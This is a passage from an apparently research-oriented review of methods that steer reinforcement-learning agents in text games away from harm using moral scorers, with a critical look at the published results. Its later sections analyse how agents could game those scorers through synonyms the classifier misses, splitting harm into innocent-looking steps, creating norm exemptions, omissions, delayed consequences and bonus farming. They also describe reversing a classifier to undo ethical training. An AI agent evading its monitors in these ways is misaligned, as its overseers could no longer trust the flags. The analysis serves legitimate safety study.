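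Al Nahian and colleagues built three small worlds in TextWorld to test the agents. In each world, earning points conflicts with good conduct in a different way. The agents were actor-critics, which use one network to choose actions and another to estimate how well those actions will turn out. The baseline was an unmodified actor-critic, and the team averaged results over five training runs.

**Playground World** has a locker room, a meeting room and a playground. The agent plays a member of a sports team who has to collect and put on sports gear, join the team meeting and go out to play. Joining the meeting earns the largest reward. The agent can also help its teammates or interrupt them, but doesn't need to do either. All the agents learned to earn full points. The baseline learned to skip the optional actions, while about 40% of GG-pos's actions were ones the researchers counted as normative.

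That 40% is weak evidence of good conduct. The formula gives GG-pos no reward for an optional action that earns no points. The researchers also counted every action off the shortest route to the goal as normative, unless it made the agent fail. Taken literally, this includes annoying a teammate. Some of GG-pos's normative actions may just have been aimless.

In **Superhero World**, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. It earns one reward for getting information and another for using it to stop the robbery, and it fails if it goes to the wrong bank or lets the robber escape. The baseline learned to favour violence, while GG-pos and GG-mix learned to take the peaceful route almost every time. All the agents reached full points. Multiplication is most likely to work in this world because the morally important actions are the ones that earn points.

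The peaceful route's reward comes later, so the classifier has to multiply it by more than it multiplies the violent route's reward. With a delay of three commands and γ at 0.9, the ratio between the two multipliers has to be at least 1.37 (1/0.9³). It is hard to see from the published confidences how the classifier managed this, because on average it leaned slightly more towards "normative" for shooting the robbers (0.035) than for prompting a surrender (0.015). Those figures are normalised, but the agents learned from raw scores, which may have differed more.

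**Clerk World** is a post office with ten forms scattered around it. The agent earns a small reward for stamping a form and a larger one for finishing. It can also aid or question a customer or coworker, but each time it does, a random form stops giving a reward, which simulates the working time lost to helping people. GG-pos and GG-mix learned to help almost nobody, like the baseline.

Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the ethical reward was too small to make up for the lost points. Judging by their formulas, the more basic problem is that helping a customer earns no points, so its reward stays at zero whatever score the classifier gives it. An added bonus could have worked if it exceeded the expected loss from the form. But a bonus for a repeatable action brings back the problem of the bicycle, since the agent could keep helping the same customer until the episode's 50 steps ran out.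 The researchers' third agent, which used policy shaping, did help people, but it lost a considerable number of points by doing so.

### Taking account of consequences

The main advantage of reward methods is that the reward comes after the action, so a scorer could base it on the game's reply, including the report that the cake exploded.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out this advantage, but the scorer in their experiment read only the command. The oracle had the advantage because the reference labels depend on what actually happened. Part of the gap between 2.15 and 1.26 may therefore reflect information about outcomes rather than better moral judgement. Training an agent with a scorer that reads the reply would help show how much.

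Reward methods also account for an action's later consequences. In Q-learning, a penalty lowers the value of the steps before it, just as points raise it. Suppose the agent takes a job as a smuggler's lookout, and two commands later the only way forward is to kill a customs officer. With γ at 0.9, the penalty for the killing lowers the value of taking the job by 0.81w. The agent can therefore learn to refuse the job even if the scorer doesn't flag "accept job" as wrong.

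Learning this way requires the agent to commit the harm during training, probably many times, before the penalty affects the earlier steps. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that agents shouldn't have to learn by trial and error that murder is bad. In a game the victims are fictional, but the objection would be serious for an agent that trained among real people.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

In constrained learning, the designer sets a limit on violations instead of choosing a weight, and training aims to maximize the agent's points within that limit. *Ethics in Action* (Li, Devidze and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to the Infocom games.

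Their agent has a third network besides the actor and the critic. This moral critic estimates the violations that will follow from each action, M(s, a), and learns in the same way as a Q-value, with violations in place of points. Its target is

c + γ · M(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the action just taken was a violation and 0 if it wasn't, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take next. The actor then prefers actions with high Q-values and low values of w × M. The weight w, known in this setting as a *Lagrange multiplier*, changes as training goes on:

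w ← max(0, w + η × (M − d))

Here d is the limit, M is the current average estimate and η is a small step size. The penalty rises when the agent is expected to commit more violations than the limit allows, and falls, possibly to zero, when the agent is well within the limit.

Li and colleagues criticise fixed penalties on an agent's Q-values as myopic because they depend only on the immediate action. An agent that refuses one minor wrong may end up where every remaining option is worse, whereas an agent with a moral critic can commit the minor wrong to avoid the worse ones. This argument is sound for policy shaping, but an ordinary penalty in the reward already lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to later violations. Li and colleagues did not compare their agent with one trained on such a penalty.

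The value of c comes from the reference labels, so this is an oracle method, and its results don't show how well a scorer would do in the same role. The researchers also reduced the labels to yes or no, so a degree 1 action, such as dropping a bird's nest from a tree in *Zork I*, counts as much as a killing.

They published their results as learning curves for five games, with three runs of each method. They compared the constrained agent with the same agent without a limit in three games, and the constrained agent committed fewer violations in all three. It kept its game score in *Suspect* but lost some in *Zork I* and *The Witness*. They also tried starting the weight at 5 and at 10. This choice affected their agent's violations less than the choice between fixed weights of 5 and 10 affected those of a policy-shaped agent.

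They attribute this stability to the adjusting weight, but the weight may have barely changed. The step size began at 0.0001 and training lasted at most 15,000 steps. With one update per step, the weight would rise by only 1.5 even if the agent stayed a full violation above the limit throughout. A run whose weight started at 10 would still have a much heavier penalty than one whose weight started at 5. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, which could explain the difference in sensitivity.

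Li and colleagues then let the training procedure tune η as well. This reduced violations in *The Witness* with both starting weights. In *Moonmist* it helped with a starting weight of 10 but not with 5. Larger training batches made the tuning more reliable, but they found no single setting that suited every game. The method removes the need to choose w but requires several other choices.

A designer without reference labels could set c to 1 whenever a scorer flags an action, but the limit would then apply to flags instead of violations. Most flags are likely to be false alarms, so a strict limit would mostly teach the agent to avoid harmless actions that the scorer flags.

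A limit of this kind applies only on average, even with perfect labels. Singh and colleagues compared three agents that earned similar points in Craftax. The first had a light fixed penalty, the second had a Lagrange multiplier with a limit of 0.5 killings per episode on average, and the third earned credit for points only while it had killed no more than once in the current episode.

| Method | Average game score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
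|---|---|---|---|
| Light fixed penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Limit within each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The methods were indistinguishable when the researchers plotted average score against average violations, and each lost about 16% of the points when killings were pushed close to zero. They differed in how the killings were spread across episodes. An agent under an average limit can offset a few terrible episodes with many clean ones. The published violation scores for reward-shaped agents in the Infocom games are averages over episodes, so those agents' violations could also be concentrated in a few episodes.

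## Using the score to block or re-rank actions

Policy shaping leaves the game reward alone and changes the agent's preferences when it picks an action. Hendrycks and colleagues did this by lowering the Q-value of every candidate that the scorer rates as too wrong. If f(a) is the scorer's rating of action a, then

Q′(o, a) = Q(o, a) − w if f(a) > τ, and Q′(o, a) = Q(o, a) otherwise

They set w to 10 and τ to 0.39. The agent then chooses as before, but with probabilities proportional to e^Q′ instead of e^Q.

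A penalty of 10 divides a flagged action's odds against any unflagged action by about 22,000 (e¹⁰), which effectively bans it. But if the scorer flags every candidate, they all lose 10, so the differences between them stay the same and the agent acts as though it had no scorer.

### One choice worked through

Suppose an agent has found a jewelled egg that belongs to someone else, and its list has four commands. "Take egg" and "steal egg" do exactly the same thing in the game, so they have the same Q-value. The scorer reads only the wording and rates them 0.30 and 0.85. The Q-values and ratings here are invented:

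| Command | Q-value | Scorer's rating | Chance without a scorer | Chance with the penalty | Chance with soft shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take egg | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Steal egg | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Open window | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| North | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| **Either theft** | | | **0.75** | **0.60** | **0.14** |

The penalty nearly eliminates "steal egg", but the chance of theft falls only from 0.75 to 0.60. The agent must still choose a command, so the probability that "steal egg" loses goes to the other commands in proportion to their earlier probabilities. "Take egg", which is also theft, had the highest of these, so it gains the most.

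Lowering τ to 0.29 would also catch "take egg", along with every harmless command that the scorer rates between 0.29 and 0.39. Those could include other "take" commands, which players of these games need constantly.

An oracle would do far better because both commands run the same labelled code. Both would lose 10, and the agent would almost certainly open the window or go north. The oracle also has foresight that the scorer lacks. According to *Patronus*, a TU Delft master's thesis (Sagar, 2026), the oracle adjusts each candidate's Q-value using the label of the state that the candidate leads to.

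The last column of the table shows soft shaping, which has no threshold and subtracts w × f(a) from every Q-value. It does well in this example because "take egg" loses 3 points. But it also interferes with choices that have nothing to do with ethics. A difference of 0.05 between two harmless ratings turns into half a point, which makes going north nearly as likely as opening the window, even though going north has a much lower Q-value. A harmless command that the scorer rated 0.30 would also lose 3 points, even if it solved a puzzle.

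In Al Nahian and colleagues' post office scenario, the policy-shaped agent GG-shaped helped people, so it evidently moved towards good actions as well as away from bad ones. Hendrycks and colleagues' penalty only discourages flagged commands, so an agent subject to it can avoid them all without ever helping anyone.

### Results on the Infocom games

Hendrycks and colleagues applied policy shaping to the CALM agent in all 25 games:

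| Agent | Violation score | Percent completion | Relative violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, no shaping | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Soft shaping, commonsense scorer | 2.42 | 3.08 | 0.79 |
| Penalty, utilitarian scorer | 2.44 | 3.96 | 0.62 |
| Penalty, commonsense scorer | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| Penalty, reference labels (oracle) | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |

With the commonsense scorer, the violation score fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. The paper's text gives 64%, perhaps because someone divided the difference of 1.23 by 1.90 instead of 3.13. The text also says the score fell in 23 games, but in the per-game results it fell in 22 and rose in *Cutthroats*, *Seastalker* and *Zork II*.

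Two games account for about half of the improvement. The violation score fell from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. Across the other 23 games, the average fell 26%, from 2.53 to 1.88. *Starcross* is also weak evidence for this method in particular, because every method that Hendrycks and colleagues tried, including soft shaping, removed most of the harm there.

A later repeat of the experiment supports the 39% reduction. Ammanabrolu and colleagues ran the same shaped agent five times in each setting, with *Suspended* in place of *Sherlock*. Under the original scoring, its violation score averaged 1.98, 38% below CALM's 3.17. Their CALM figures match the 2021 ones almost exactly in every shared game, so they probably reused those results, but the shaped agent's runs were new. Its violation score in *Cutthroats* was now below CALM's, which suggests that the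 earlier rise there was chance. Violations rose again in *Seastalker* and *Zork II*.

Hendrycks and colleagues worked out how CALM would have scored if they had stopped it earlier in each episode. The shaped agent did less harm than CALM at every cut-off, so its improvement doesn't come from simply doing less. It also did less harm to itself and behaved better from the start of training.

Although the overall completion rate held steady with the scorer, completion fell by more than half in *Ballyhoo* and by nearly half in *Sherlock*, and it doubled in *Enchanter*. More importantly, an agent that earns less than 4% of the points rarely reaches the parts of a story where finishing requires harm, so these results can't show how much a ban on harmful actions would lower a capable player's completion rate.

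In *Zork I*, the oracle agent completed 2.57% of the game, compared with 5.32% for CALM and 6.49% for the agent with the scorer. Breaking into the house earns points, and presumably the oracle kept the agent from doing so while the scorer did not.

Averaged over all the games, the oracle removed 96% of the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the rest to situations that the CALM agent cannot avoid, and more than 60% of it comes from *The Witness*, *Border Zone* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The penalty therefore works well when the flags are right. When the scorer sets the flags, most of the remaining harm comes from harmful actions it fails to flag, some of which nobody could have identified from the command alone.

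### Keeping harmful commands off the list

An agent can only choose commands from its candidate list, so a designer can also try to keep harmful ones off the list. GALAD (Game-value Alignment through Action Distillation), an agent by Ammanabrolu and colleagues, does this by changing the training of the model that generates the list.

Ordinary training shows the model a passage of game text with a command that suits it, and adjusts the model to make that command more likely. Ammanabrolu and colleagues had about 687,000 such examples. Roughly a third came from transcripts of people playing, and the rest from a collection of commands that change something in the game. Delphi first rated every example, and its training loss was then multiplied by

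λ × (1 − P(bad))

Here P(bad) is Delphi's probability that the command is bad in that context, and λ is a constant. An example with P(bad) = 0.9 has one-ninth the influence of an example with P(bad) = 0.1.

Suppose players attack a troll in eight of ten encounters and feed it in the other two. Ordinary training would teach the model to propose attacking 80% of the time. If P(bad) is 0.9 for attacking and 0.1 for feeding, weighting each example by 1 − P(bad) gives counts of 0.8 and 1.8, and the model would propose attacking 31% of the time.

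That would not remove "attack troll" from the list. The agent draws 40 candidates at each step, so a command with a 31% chance per draw is almost certain to appear. Even a command with a 1% chance per draw would appear on about a third of the lists, although the sampling method ignores the least likely words and so excludes some rare commands. Ammanabrolu and colleagues therefore call their method a soft constraint. If the only example for some situation is violent, the model still learns to propose violence there.

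These are their results, counting each harmful action once, whatever its severity:

| Agent | Harm | Percent completion | Harm per point of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 2.35 | 3.48 | 0.68 |
| CALM with policy shaping | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| The same, with GALAD's training examples | 2.16 | 3.62 | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| GALAD with an oracle | 0.45 | 3.52 | 0.13 |

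According to the paper's abstract, GALAD reduces harmful behaviour by 25% compared with earlier methods. That is the drop in harm per point of progress, from 0.44 to 0.33. Harm itself fell by 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26, and the rest of the gain comes from GALAD getting further in the games.

Even the 15% difference comes almost entirely from three games: *Suspended*, *Deadline* and *Zork I*. GALAD did less harm than the policy-shaped CALM agent in 12 games, more in another 12, and the same amount in one.

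A fairer test of the weighting is to compare GALAD with the agent in the third row, which learned to propose commands from the same examples without Delphi's ratings. GALAD did 42% less harm, even though the other agent also had a scorer penalising its choices, so the weighting clearly has some effect.

The third row also shows a problem with policy shaping. Better examples raised the shaped agent's harm from 1.48 to 2.16, a 46% increase. (The paper gives 31.4%, apparently because it divides by the larger number.) The added examples teach the model to propose commands that work, including some harmful ones that the scorer misses. Ammanabrolu and colleagues didn't test an unshaped agent with the same list, so we don't know how much harm the scorer was still preventing.

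Adding policy shaping to GALAD did not improve it and made the agent up to five times slower. The scorer was the same smaller version of Delphi used in the reward-shaping test. It probably misses many of the same cases as the full version, and more of its flags would again have been false alarms.

The oracle result is harder to explain. Under the original scoring, GALAD with an oracle had a violation score of 0.53, four times that of CALM with an oracle. GALAD has fewer harmful candidate actions, so one would expect its score to be lower. The change of one game explains little of the gap.

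GALAD's practical advantage is that it doesn't need to run a scorer during play, but it is harder to adjust. A designer who finds the agent too cautious or too harmful has to retrain the model that writes the list of candidate actions. The designer also can't look up which harmful options the agent rejected, because many of them were never on the list.

### Steering an agent after training

Mujtaba and colleagues took agents that had already trained on points alone and steered them only while they played. This is test-time policy shaping. It needs no retraining of the agent, and the designer can change its strength or its target at any moment. They tested it on ten MACHIAVELLI games, with an agent trained separately for each, using this formula:

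π(a) = (1 − α) × P_game(a) + α × P_scorer(a)

π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a. P_game comes from the agent's Q-values in the usual way. P_scorer is proportional to e raised to −C(a), where C(a) is the classifier's raw output for the violation that the designer wants to avoid, so safer choices get higher probabilities. The mixing weight α (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) runs from 0, which ignores the scorer, to 1, which ignores the Q-values.

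Mixing probabilities, unlike subtracting a penalty, is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin at every step. With probability α the scorer picks the action without regard to points, and otherwise the agent picks as though it had no scorer. If the trained agent would kill someone with probability 0.9, then with α = 0.5 it still does so at least 45% of the time.

If we treat the ratings as probabilities in the egg example, a half-weight mix leaves "steal egg" with a chance of 0.19, whereas the penalty of 10 reduced it to almost zero. But the mix lowers the total chance of theft more than the penalty did, to 0.42, because it also shifts probability from "take egg" to safer commands. The most likely command becomes "north", which has the lowest Q-value.

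The next table gives the main results. The "artificial conscience" agent is the one shaped in training, and violations are again scaled so that the random agent's average is 100.

| Agent | Points earned (%) | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, trained on points | 29.67 | 162 |
| Agent shaped in training | 27.65 | 106 |
| Test-time shaping, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Test-time shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
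| Test-time shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random agent | 11.98 | 100 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 |

Half weight lowers violations by 62 points, a result Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise, but choosing at random lowers them by just as much. The plain agent earns 17.7 percentage points more than the random agent. The half-weight agent keeps only a fifth of that lead, and the full-weight agent earns no more than a random player. Much of the half-weight agent's reduction in violations could come from pursuing points less effectively, since pursuing points raised violations above 100 in these games.

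The agent shaped in training did much better on this trade-off. It kept 89% of the lead in points and reduced violations to 106. Test-time shaping at α = 0.2 resulted in the same number of violations but kept 8 percentage points less of the lead.

The totals understate what the scorer achieves, though, because each test-time agent avoids only one type of violation and the totals average over agents with different targets. On their own targets, the full-weight agents scored 50 for killing, 47 for intending harm and 65 for deception. Random play can't explain those scores, so the classifiers do steer the agents away from the targeted violations. At half weight the effect is smaller and less consistent, with scores of 75 for intending harm, 79 for deception and 101 for killing. The figures for physical harm are uncertain, because the main results give 85 at half weight and 62 at full weight,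 while another table for the same agents gives 104 and 91.

Ten games is also a small sample given how much the games differ. The plain agent's killing score averaged 162 with a standard deviation of 190. Most of the reductions were statistically significant, but those for stealing, spying and trespassing were not.

Points fall so fast partly because small interruptions add up. Suppose a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row between two options, and the scorer's picks are correct half the time. With α at 0.2, each step goes right with probability 0.9, and the whole sequence goes right only 12% of the time. Many of these games are more forgiving, but interruptions still reduce the points earned.

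The other possible reason is planning. An agent trained on points alone may head for a reward that requires a killing, and the scorer would block or down-rank that action only at the last step. An agent trained with the scorer's penalty could have learned to go elsewhere.

One of Mujtaba and colleagues' experiments suggests that the mixing itself causes much of the drop in points. They applied test-time shaping at α = 0.2 to the agent that was already shaped in training. Its points fell from 27.65% to 18.3%, while its violations fell only from 106 to 104. That agent had learned its routes with shaping in place, so disrupted plans are a less likely explanation for the drop.

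The comparison between the two methods therefore doesn't show that steering works better during training, because the methods also differ in their scorer and in whether they subtract a penalty or mix probabilities. Subtracting a penalty from the plain agent's Q-values at test time would separate these factors. It wouldn't change the agent's choices when the scorer flagged nothing, but these classifiers raise so many false alarms that this might be rare.

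Even an oracle can't make play in these games harmless. When it was used to reduce killing, the agent still killed 30% as often as the random agent. Some scenes offer only choices that involve a violation.

Test-time shaping also works in reverse. Mujtaba and colleagues took the agent that had been shaped in training and steered it towards violations by flipping the sign of the classifier's output. At α = 0.8, its killing score rose from 102 to 163, about the same as the plain agent's, and its deception score rose from 98 to 162. They present this as a way to correct an agent trained on the wrong values, but whoever runs the agent can also use it to undo ethical training with a small classifier.

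### Scorers with several moral dimensions

A single rating doesn't show whether an action is theft or cruelty, so a designer can't use it to weight one more heavily than the other. Two theses from TU Delft address this with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (sometimes called purity). Each has an opposite, such as harm for care and cheating for fairness.

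Timmerman (2023), in the bachelor's thesis *Optimising a Pluralist Definition of Morality for AI Agents in Text-based Games*, first looked for a scorer that could rate game commands on all five, but neither of the two candidates was usable. Of 465 morally relevant actions in the expert walkthroughs, a BERT model trained on tweets detected one, and MoralStrength, which looks up each word in a moral dictionary, detected ten. Terse commands such as "get glasses" contain few words with any moral content. A dictionary does make ratings easy to explain, and De Leeuw (2023) used that property to study MoralStrength's limitations in the same games.

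Timmerman and four fellow students therefore labelled one game, *Suspect*, by hand, giving each action a score from −3 to 3 on every foundation. "Try to break the lock", for instance, got −2 for fairness and −2 for authority. The agent scaled these scores to between −1 and 1 and added them to its Q-values. Each version of the agent used the scores for only one foundation.

When the agents chose by probability, as CALM does, the version that ignored morality had the lowest relative violation score. The small penalty may explain this. The fairness agent's penalty for breaking the lock is 0.67, which only about halves the action's odds. The care and purity versions did best when the agents always took the command with the highest value, because even a small penalty can change which command ranks first when the values are close.

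Sagar went back to a penalty weight of 10 and used five games. The formula is

Q′(o, a) = Q(o, a) − w × Σ pᵢ × (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

The sum runs over the five foundations. For each one, viceᵢ is 1 if the action violates it and virtueᵢ is 1 if the action upholds it. The weights pᵢ form a moral profile and add up to 1.

With equal weights of 0.2, violating one foundation carries a penalty of 2 points, which is far from a ban. The formula also gives some odd penalties. A killing that counts only as harm loses 2 points, while picking a policeman's pocket loses 4 if it counts as both cheating and subversion. Stealing medicine for a dying man could lose none, because the care cancels the cheating. This last result departs from the pro tanto approach, in which a good aspect never erases a bad one, though some people will welcome it.

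The five-part labels came from a language model, Qwen3-14B, which read the benchmark's descriptions of its labelled scenes. Sagar's agents therefore had something close to an oracle, and Sagar judged them by the same labels that steered them. Sagar checked 150 of the labels, fully agreed with 71%, and found 19% entirely wrong. The model's answers were highly consistent across three runs, so it made much the same mistakes each time.

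| Agent | Percent completion | Vices per point of progress | The same, without *Enchanter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 6.55 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| CALM with the commonsense scorer | 5.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Five foundations, equal weights | 6.29 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The agent with five foundations committed about a third as many vices as CALM while making the same progress. Given how it got its labels, this mostly confirms that policy shaping works when the flags are accurate. The commonsense scorer did no better than no scorer, but it had also done little in these five games in 2021, lowering their average violation score by only 16%.

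*Enchanter* needs separate treatment because of a labelling error. When the player tries to walk into danger, the game blocks the move and prints a warning, and Qwen3-14B labelled that warning as an act of care by the player. Sagar's agents appeared much more virtuous than the others, but almost all of that advantage disappears without *Enchanter*.

Sagar also tried profiles based on surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. The liberal profile gives care a weight of 0.26, and the conservative one gives it 0.20. As expected, the liberal agent did the least harm, averaging 0.79 per episode, followed by the moderate agent at 0.83 and the conservative one at 0.88. But the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and the moderate agent cheated least, although the liberal profile gives fairness the most weight.

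The games limit what a moral profile can change. Harm makes up 63% of the foundation labels in these five games, and cheating another 14%. Sanctity has only one positive label. Loyalty and betrayal together account for 18 of the 767 labels, so a profile that emphasizes loyalty would have very few actions to affect.

In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues present HuMAL, an algorithm that learns an individual's values instead of taking them from a theory. It learns while the agent plays, using a small amount of that person's feedback. This avoids deciding in advance which moral dimensions matter, but the agent can still learn only about situations the game presents.

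## How an agent can game the scorer

If a scorer misses one theft in three on a test set, ordinary error should make it miss about one in three during play too, as long as the thefts weren't selected based on its ratings. Gaming starts when the agent's training, or its choice among commands, favours actions partly because of how the scorer rates them. The harmful actions the agent takes are then no longer a fair sample, and the scorer may miss most of them.

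The number of harms a scorer misses doesn't by itself show whether the agent is gaming it. Suppose an agent without a scorer commits ten harms per episode, six of which a scorer would flag. If the scorer blocks those six and the agent otherwise behaves as before, the four missed harms are ones it would have committed anyway. If the agent commits seven unflagged harms instead, adding the scorer has led to three new ones. Some may occur because an agent that can't type one command has to type another, which may also be harmful. The rest come from learning or search that favours whatever the scorer passes, which can happen without the agent knowing that the scorer exists. Seven harms are still fewer than ten, so an agent can game its scorer and improve at the same time.

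No published experiment seems to have tested whether steering an agent with a moral scorer in a text-based game increases the harm that the scorer misses. Hendrycks and colleagues reported how much labelled harm their steered agents did, but not whether the part the scorer missed had grown. Most ways of gaming the scorer are therefore inferred from how the scorers and games work.

### How much pressure each method applies

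Under reward shaping, the Q-values reflect the scorer's mistakes as well as its correct judgements. The DRRN estimates these values from the words of the scene and the command, so a judgement about one command can affect the estimates for similar ones. A penalty for "steal egg" in one room can lower the estimate for "steal lamp" in another, while the unpunished "take egg" keeps the estimate for "take lamp" high. If the designer later removed the scorer, the agent would probably keep taking things while avoiding the word "steal" for some time.

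Under policy shaping, the agent still ranks unflagged commands by points, so a harmful command that earns many points and isn't flagged by the scorer ranks at the top. The game reward therefore pushes the agent specifically toward the scorer's misses that earn points.

Mujtaba and colleagues apply their scorer only at test time, so the agent can't learn to exploit it during training. This protects their method to some extent, but at each choice the agent still favors the options with the lowest predicted risk, including any whose risk the classifier underestimates. When the menu has only a few fixed options, the agent has few chances to pick one of these.

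The pressure to game the scorer is weakest in GALAD because Delphi rated GALAD's training examples in advance. Delphi's mistakes carry over into the list of candidate actions, but GALAD's training doesn't involve testing new wordings against Delphi.

### The stolen egg under reward shaping

The agent that found someone else's jewelled egg could type "take egg" or "steal egg", which do the same thing and had the same Q-value of 2.0. The scorer flagged only "steal egg". Suppose the designer subtracts w from the reward for flagged actions, and the agent always picks the command with the highest Q-value, choosing at random when two are equal.

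At first the agent types "steal egg" and "take egg" about equally often. Each theft with the word "steal" incurs a penalty of w, so the Q-value of "steal egg" falls towards 2.0 − w, while that of "take egg" stays at 2.0. Soon the agent types only "take egg". A designer watching the scorer's flags sees them fall from one theft in two to none, although the agent still steals the egg every time.

The result is less stark under the DRRN's rule for choosing actions. A penalty of 10 lowers the chance of theft from 0.75 to 0.60, as policy shaping did, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it only to 0.70.

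Because the scorer misses the synonym "take egg", the penalty on "steal egg" also fails to discourage the steps that lead up to the theft. With γ at 0.9 and no immediate reward, entering the room that contains the egg is worth 0.9 × 2.0, or 1.8, however large the penalty is, because "take egg" remains the best command there. If the scorer flagged both wordings and w were 10, the best remaining command would be "open window" at 1.2, and entering the room would be worth 1.08.

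The closest experiment is the paraphrase test by Al Nahian and colleagues, in which misjudged wording changed what an agent learned. The researchers chose the paraphrases, so the test doesn't show an agent seeking out such wording. In their main experiments, the agent couldn't choose the wording either, because the game picked one of three descriptions at random each time it acted. The inference that an agent can learn to switch to wording that passes the scorer is well grounded, but nobody has measured this behavior.

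### How quickly a search finds a gap

The egg example needed only two wordings. Games often accept more than that. Ammanabrolu and colleagues give "carry" and "take" as verbs that a game treats as identical, and "throw", "discard" and "put" as another such group. If a scorer misses a share m of harmful wordings, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n wordings passes is

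1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

A scorer with 90% recall misses 10% of harmful wordings (m = 10%). If an agent can word the same harm in five ways, at least one passes with probability 0.41, and with 20 wordings the probability is 0.88. The scorer would therefore stop most harms that the agent words in only one way, but few that it can word in 20.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. One model rates all the wordings, and it tends to give similar ratings to similar sentences. Many misses also have a common cause. A scorer that reads only "I take egg." doesn't know who owns the egg, and it has the same gap in its knowledge when it reads "I carry egg." In the extreme case, it misses every wording of some harms and no wording of others, and trying more of them gains the agent nothing. The middle column of this table shows a milder case, in which the scorer misses 18% of wordings for half of the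 harms and 2% for the other half:

| Wordings tried | Misses independent | Some harms easier to disguise | All wordings pass or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The average miss rate is 10% in every column, so a test set with one wording of each harm could not distinguish these scorers.

Actual scorers can be easier or harder to game than the one in the example. The menu-game classifiers of Mujtaba and colleagues miss 10.4% of violations on average, close to the figure above, but the menus fix the wording, so an agent can only look for a different choice. The commonsense scorer for the Infocom games may miss about two thirds of harmful commands, in which case an agent would hardly need to search. But few of CALM's 30 candidate actions are synonyms of one another, so an agent can probably try closer to five wordings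 for one harm than 20.

### Harm in innocent steps

An agent can also game the scorer without synonyms, by splitting a harmful act into commands that are harmless on their own. Suppose a player poisons a count with the commands "take vial", "pour vial into decanter", "ring bell" and "wait". A scorer that reads one command at a time has no basis for flagging any of them. The reference label would presumably apply on the turn when the count drinks, and the player's command on that turn is "wait".

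A scorer that reads the scene could connect the vial with the decanter if the text it reads goes back far enough. Delphi reads only the last two pieces of game text, so it has no more information about the vial than the simpler scorer if the label appeared five turns earlier. Given what these scorers read, they would let such sequences pass, but it is hypothetical that an agent would learn to prefer them. The agent would need to complete the sequence by chance, earn points for it, and be penalised for the direct attack.

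Scoring a command together with its scene also creates a weakness that a command-only scorer doesn't have. Delphi rates killing a bear to save a child as acceptable. An agent that earns points for a bearskin could lead a child into the woods and then kill the bear, and the scorer would rate the killing as acceptable because of a danger the agent had created.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls a related problem "norm avoidance". The thesis describes agents that learn by trial and error, supervised by a program that reasons about explicit norms and their exceptions. While developing this system, Alcaraz found that such an agent can end up gaming the norms, and compares this to *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing what the designer wanted. In some test settings, the agent itself can bring about the state in which a norm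 no longer applies. The system doesn't use a learned scorer, so the result isn't direct evidence about Delphi, but it suggests that an agent could still create the conditions that exempt it from a norm even if the scorer made no classification errors.

### Omissions and late consequences

An agent can avoid a penalty by leaving someone in danger. If a guest is drowning in the pond and the player types "north", the scorer receives only "I go north." Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a similar choice, in which the agent can help a victim, leave without helping, steal from the victim or destroy evidence. The game reward is zero in all four cases. A scorer might flag the theft and the destruction of evidence, but the text for walking away contains no sign of wrongdoing.

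Leaving the guest saves time that the agent can spend on points, so an agent under either kind of shaping has a reason to do it. This counts as gaming if the designer wanted good conduct, but not if the aim was only to prevent active harm. The violation score probably has the same gap as the scorer, because its labels mostly mark actions rather than omissions.

Late consequences are a problem even for a scorer that reads the game's reply. Suppose opening a sluice gate floods a village 20 turns later, and the scorer penalizes the agent when the flood happens. With γ at 0.9, only 12% of the penalty (0.9²⁰) counts against the command that opened the gate, so a penalty of 0.5 shrinks to 0.06 points and a penalty of 10 to 1.2. If the episode ends at 100 steps and the agent opens the gate at step 85, the agent never receives the penalty. Policy shaping with a scorer that reads only the command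 never penalizes the flood.

These gaps follow from the arithmetic and the input format. Nobody has reported an agent in these games that learned to time its harmful actions, and learning to do so would require a much better planner than the agents of 2021.

### Repeating whatever earns praise

A penalty can only teach an agent what to avoid. If a designer also adds a bonus for actions that the scorer rates well, the agent may repeat the best-rated action endlessly to keep collecting the bonus, like the bicycle-riding agent that went in circles.

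Al Nahian and colleagues list the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier's average confidences for 36 commands. "Take off gear" leans furthest towards "normative", with 0.354 for normative and 0.187 for non-normative. "Help teammates" is a very close second, and "ignore meeting" leans slightly further towards normative than "pay attention". An agent that earned a bonus in proportion to these margins could do very well by repeatedly taking off its gear and putting it back on in the locker room until time ran out.

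The example is hypothetical but uses real ratings. Al Nahian and colleagues' reward formulas gave no bonus for actions that earned no points.

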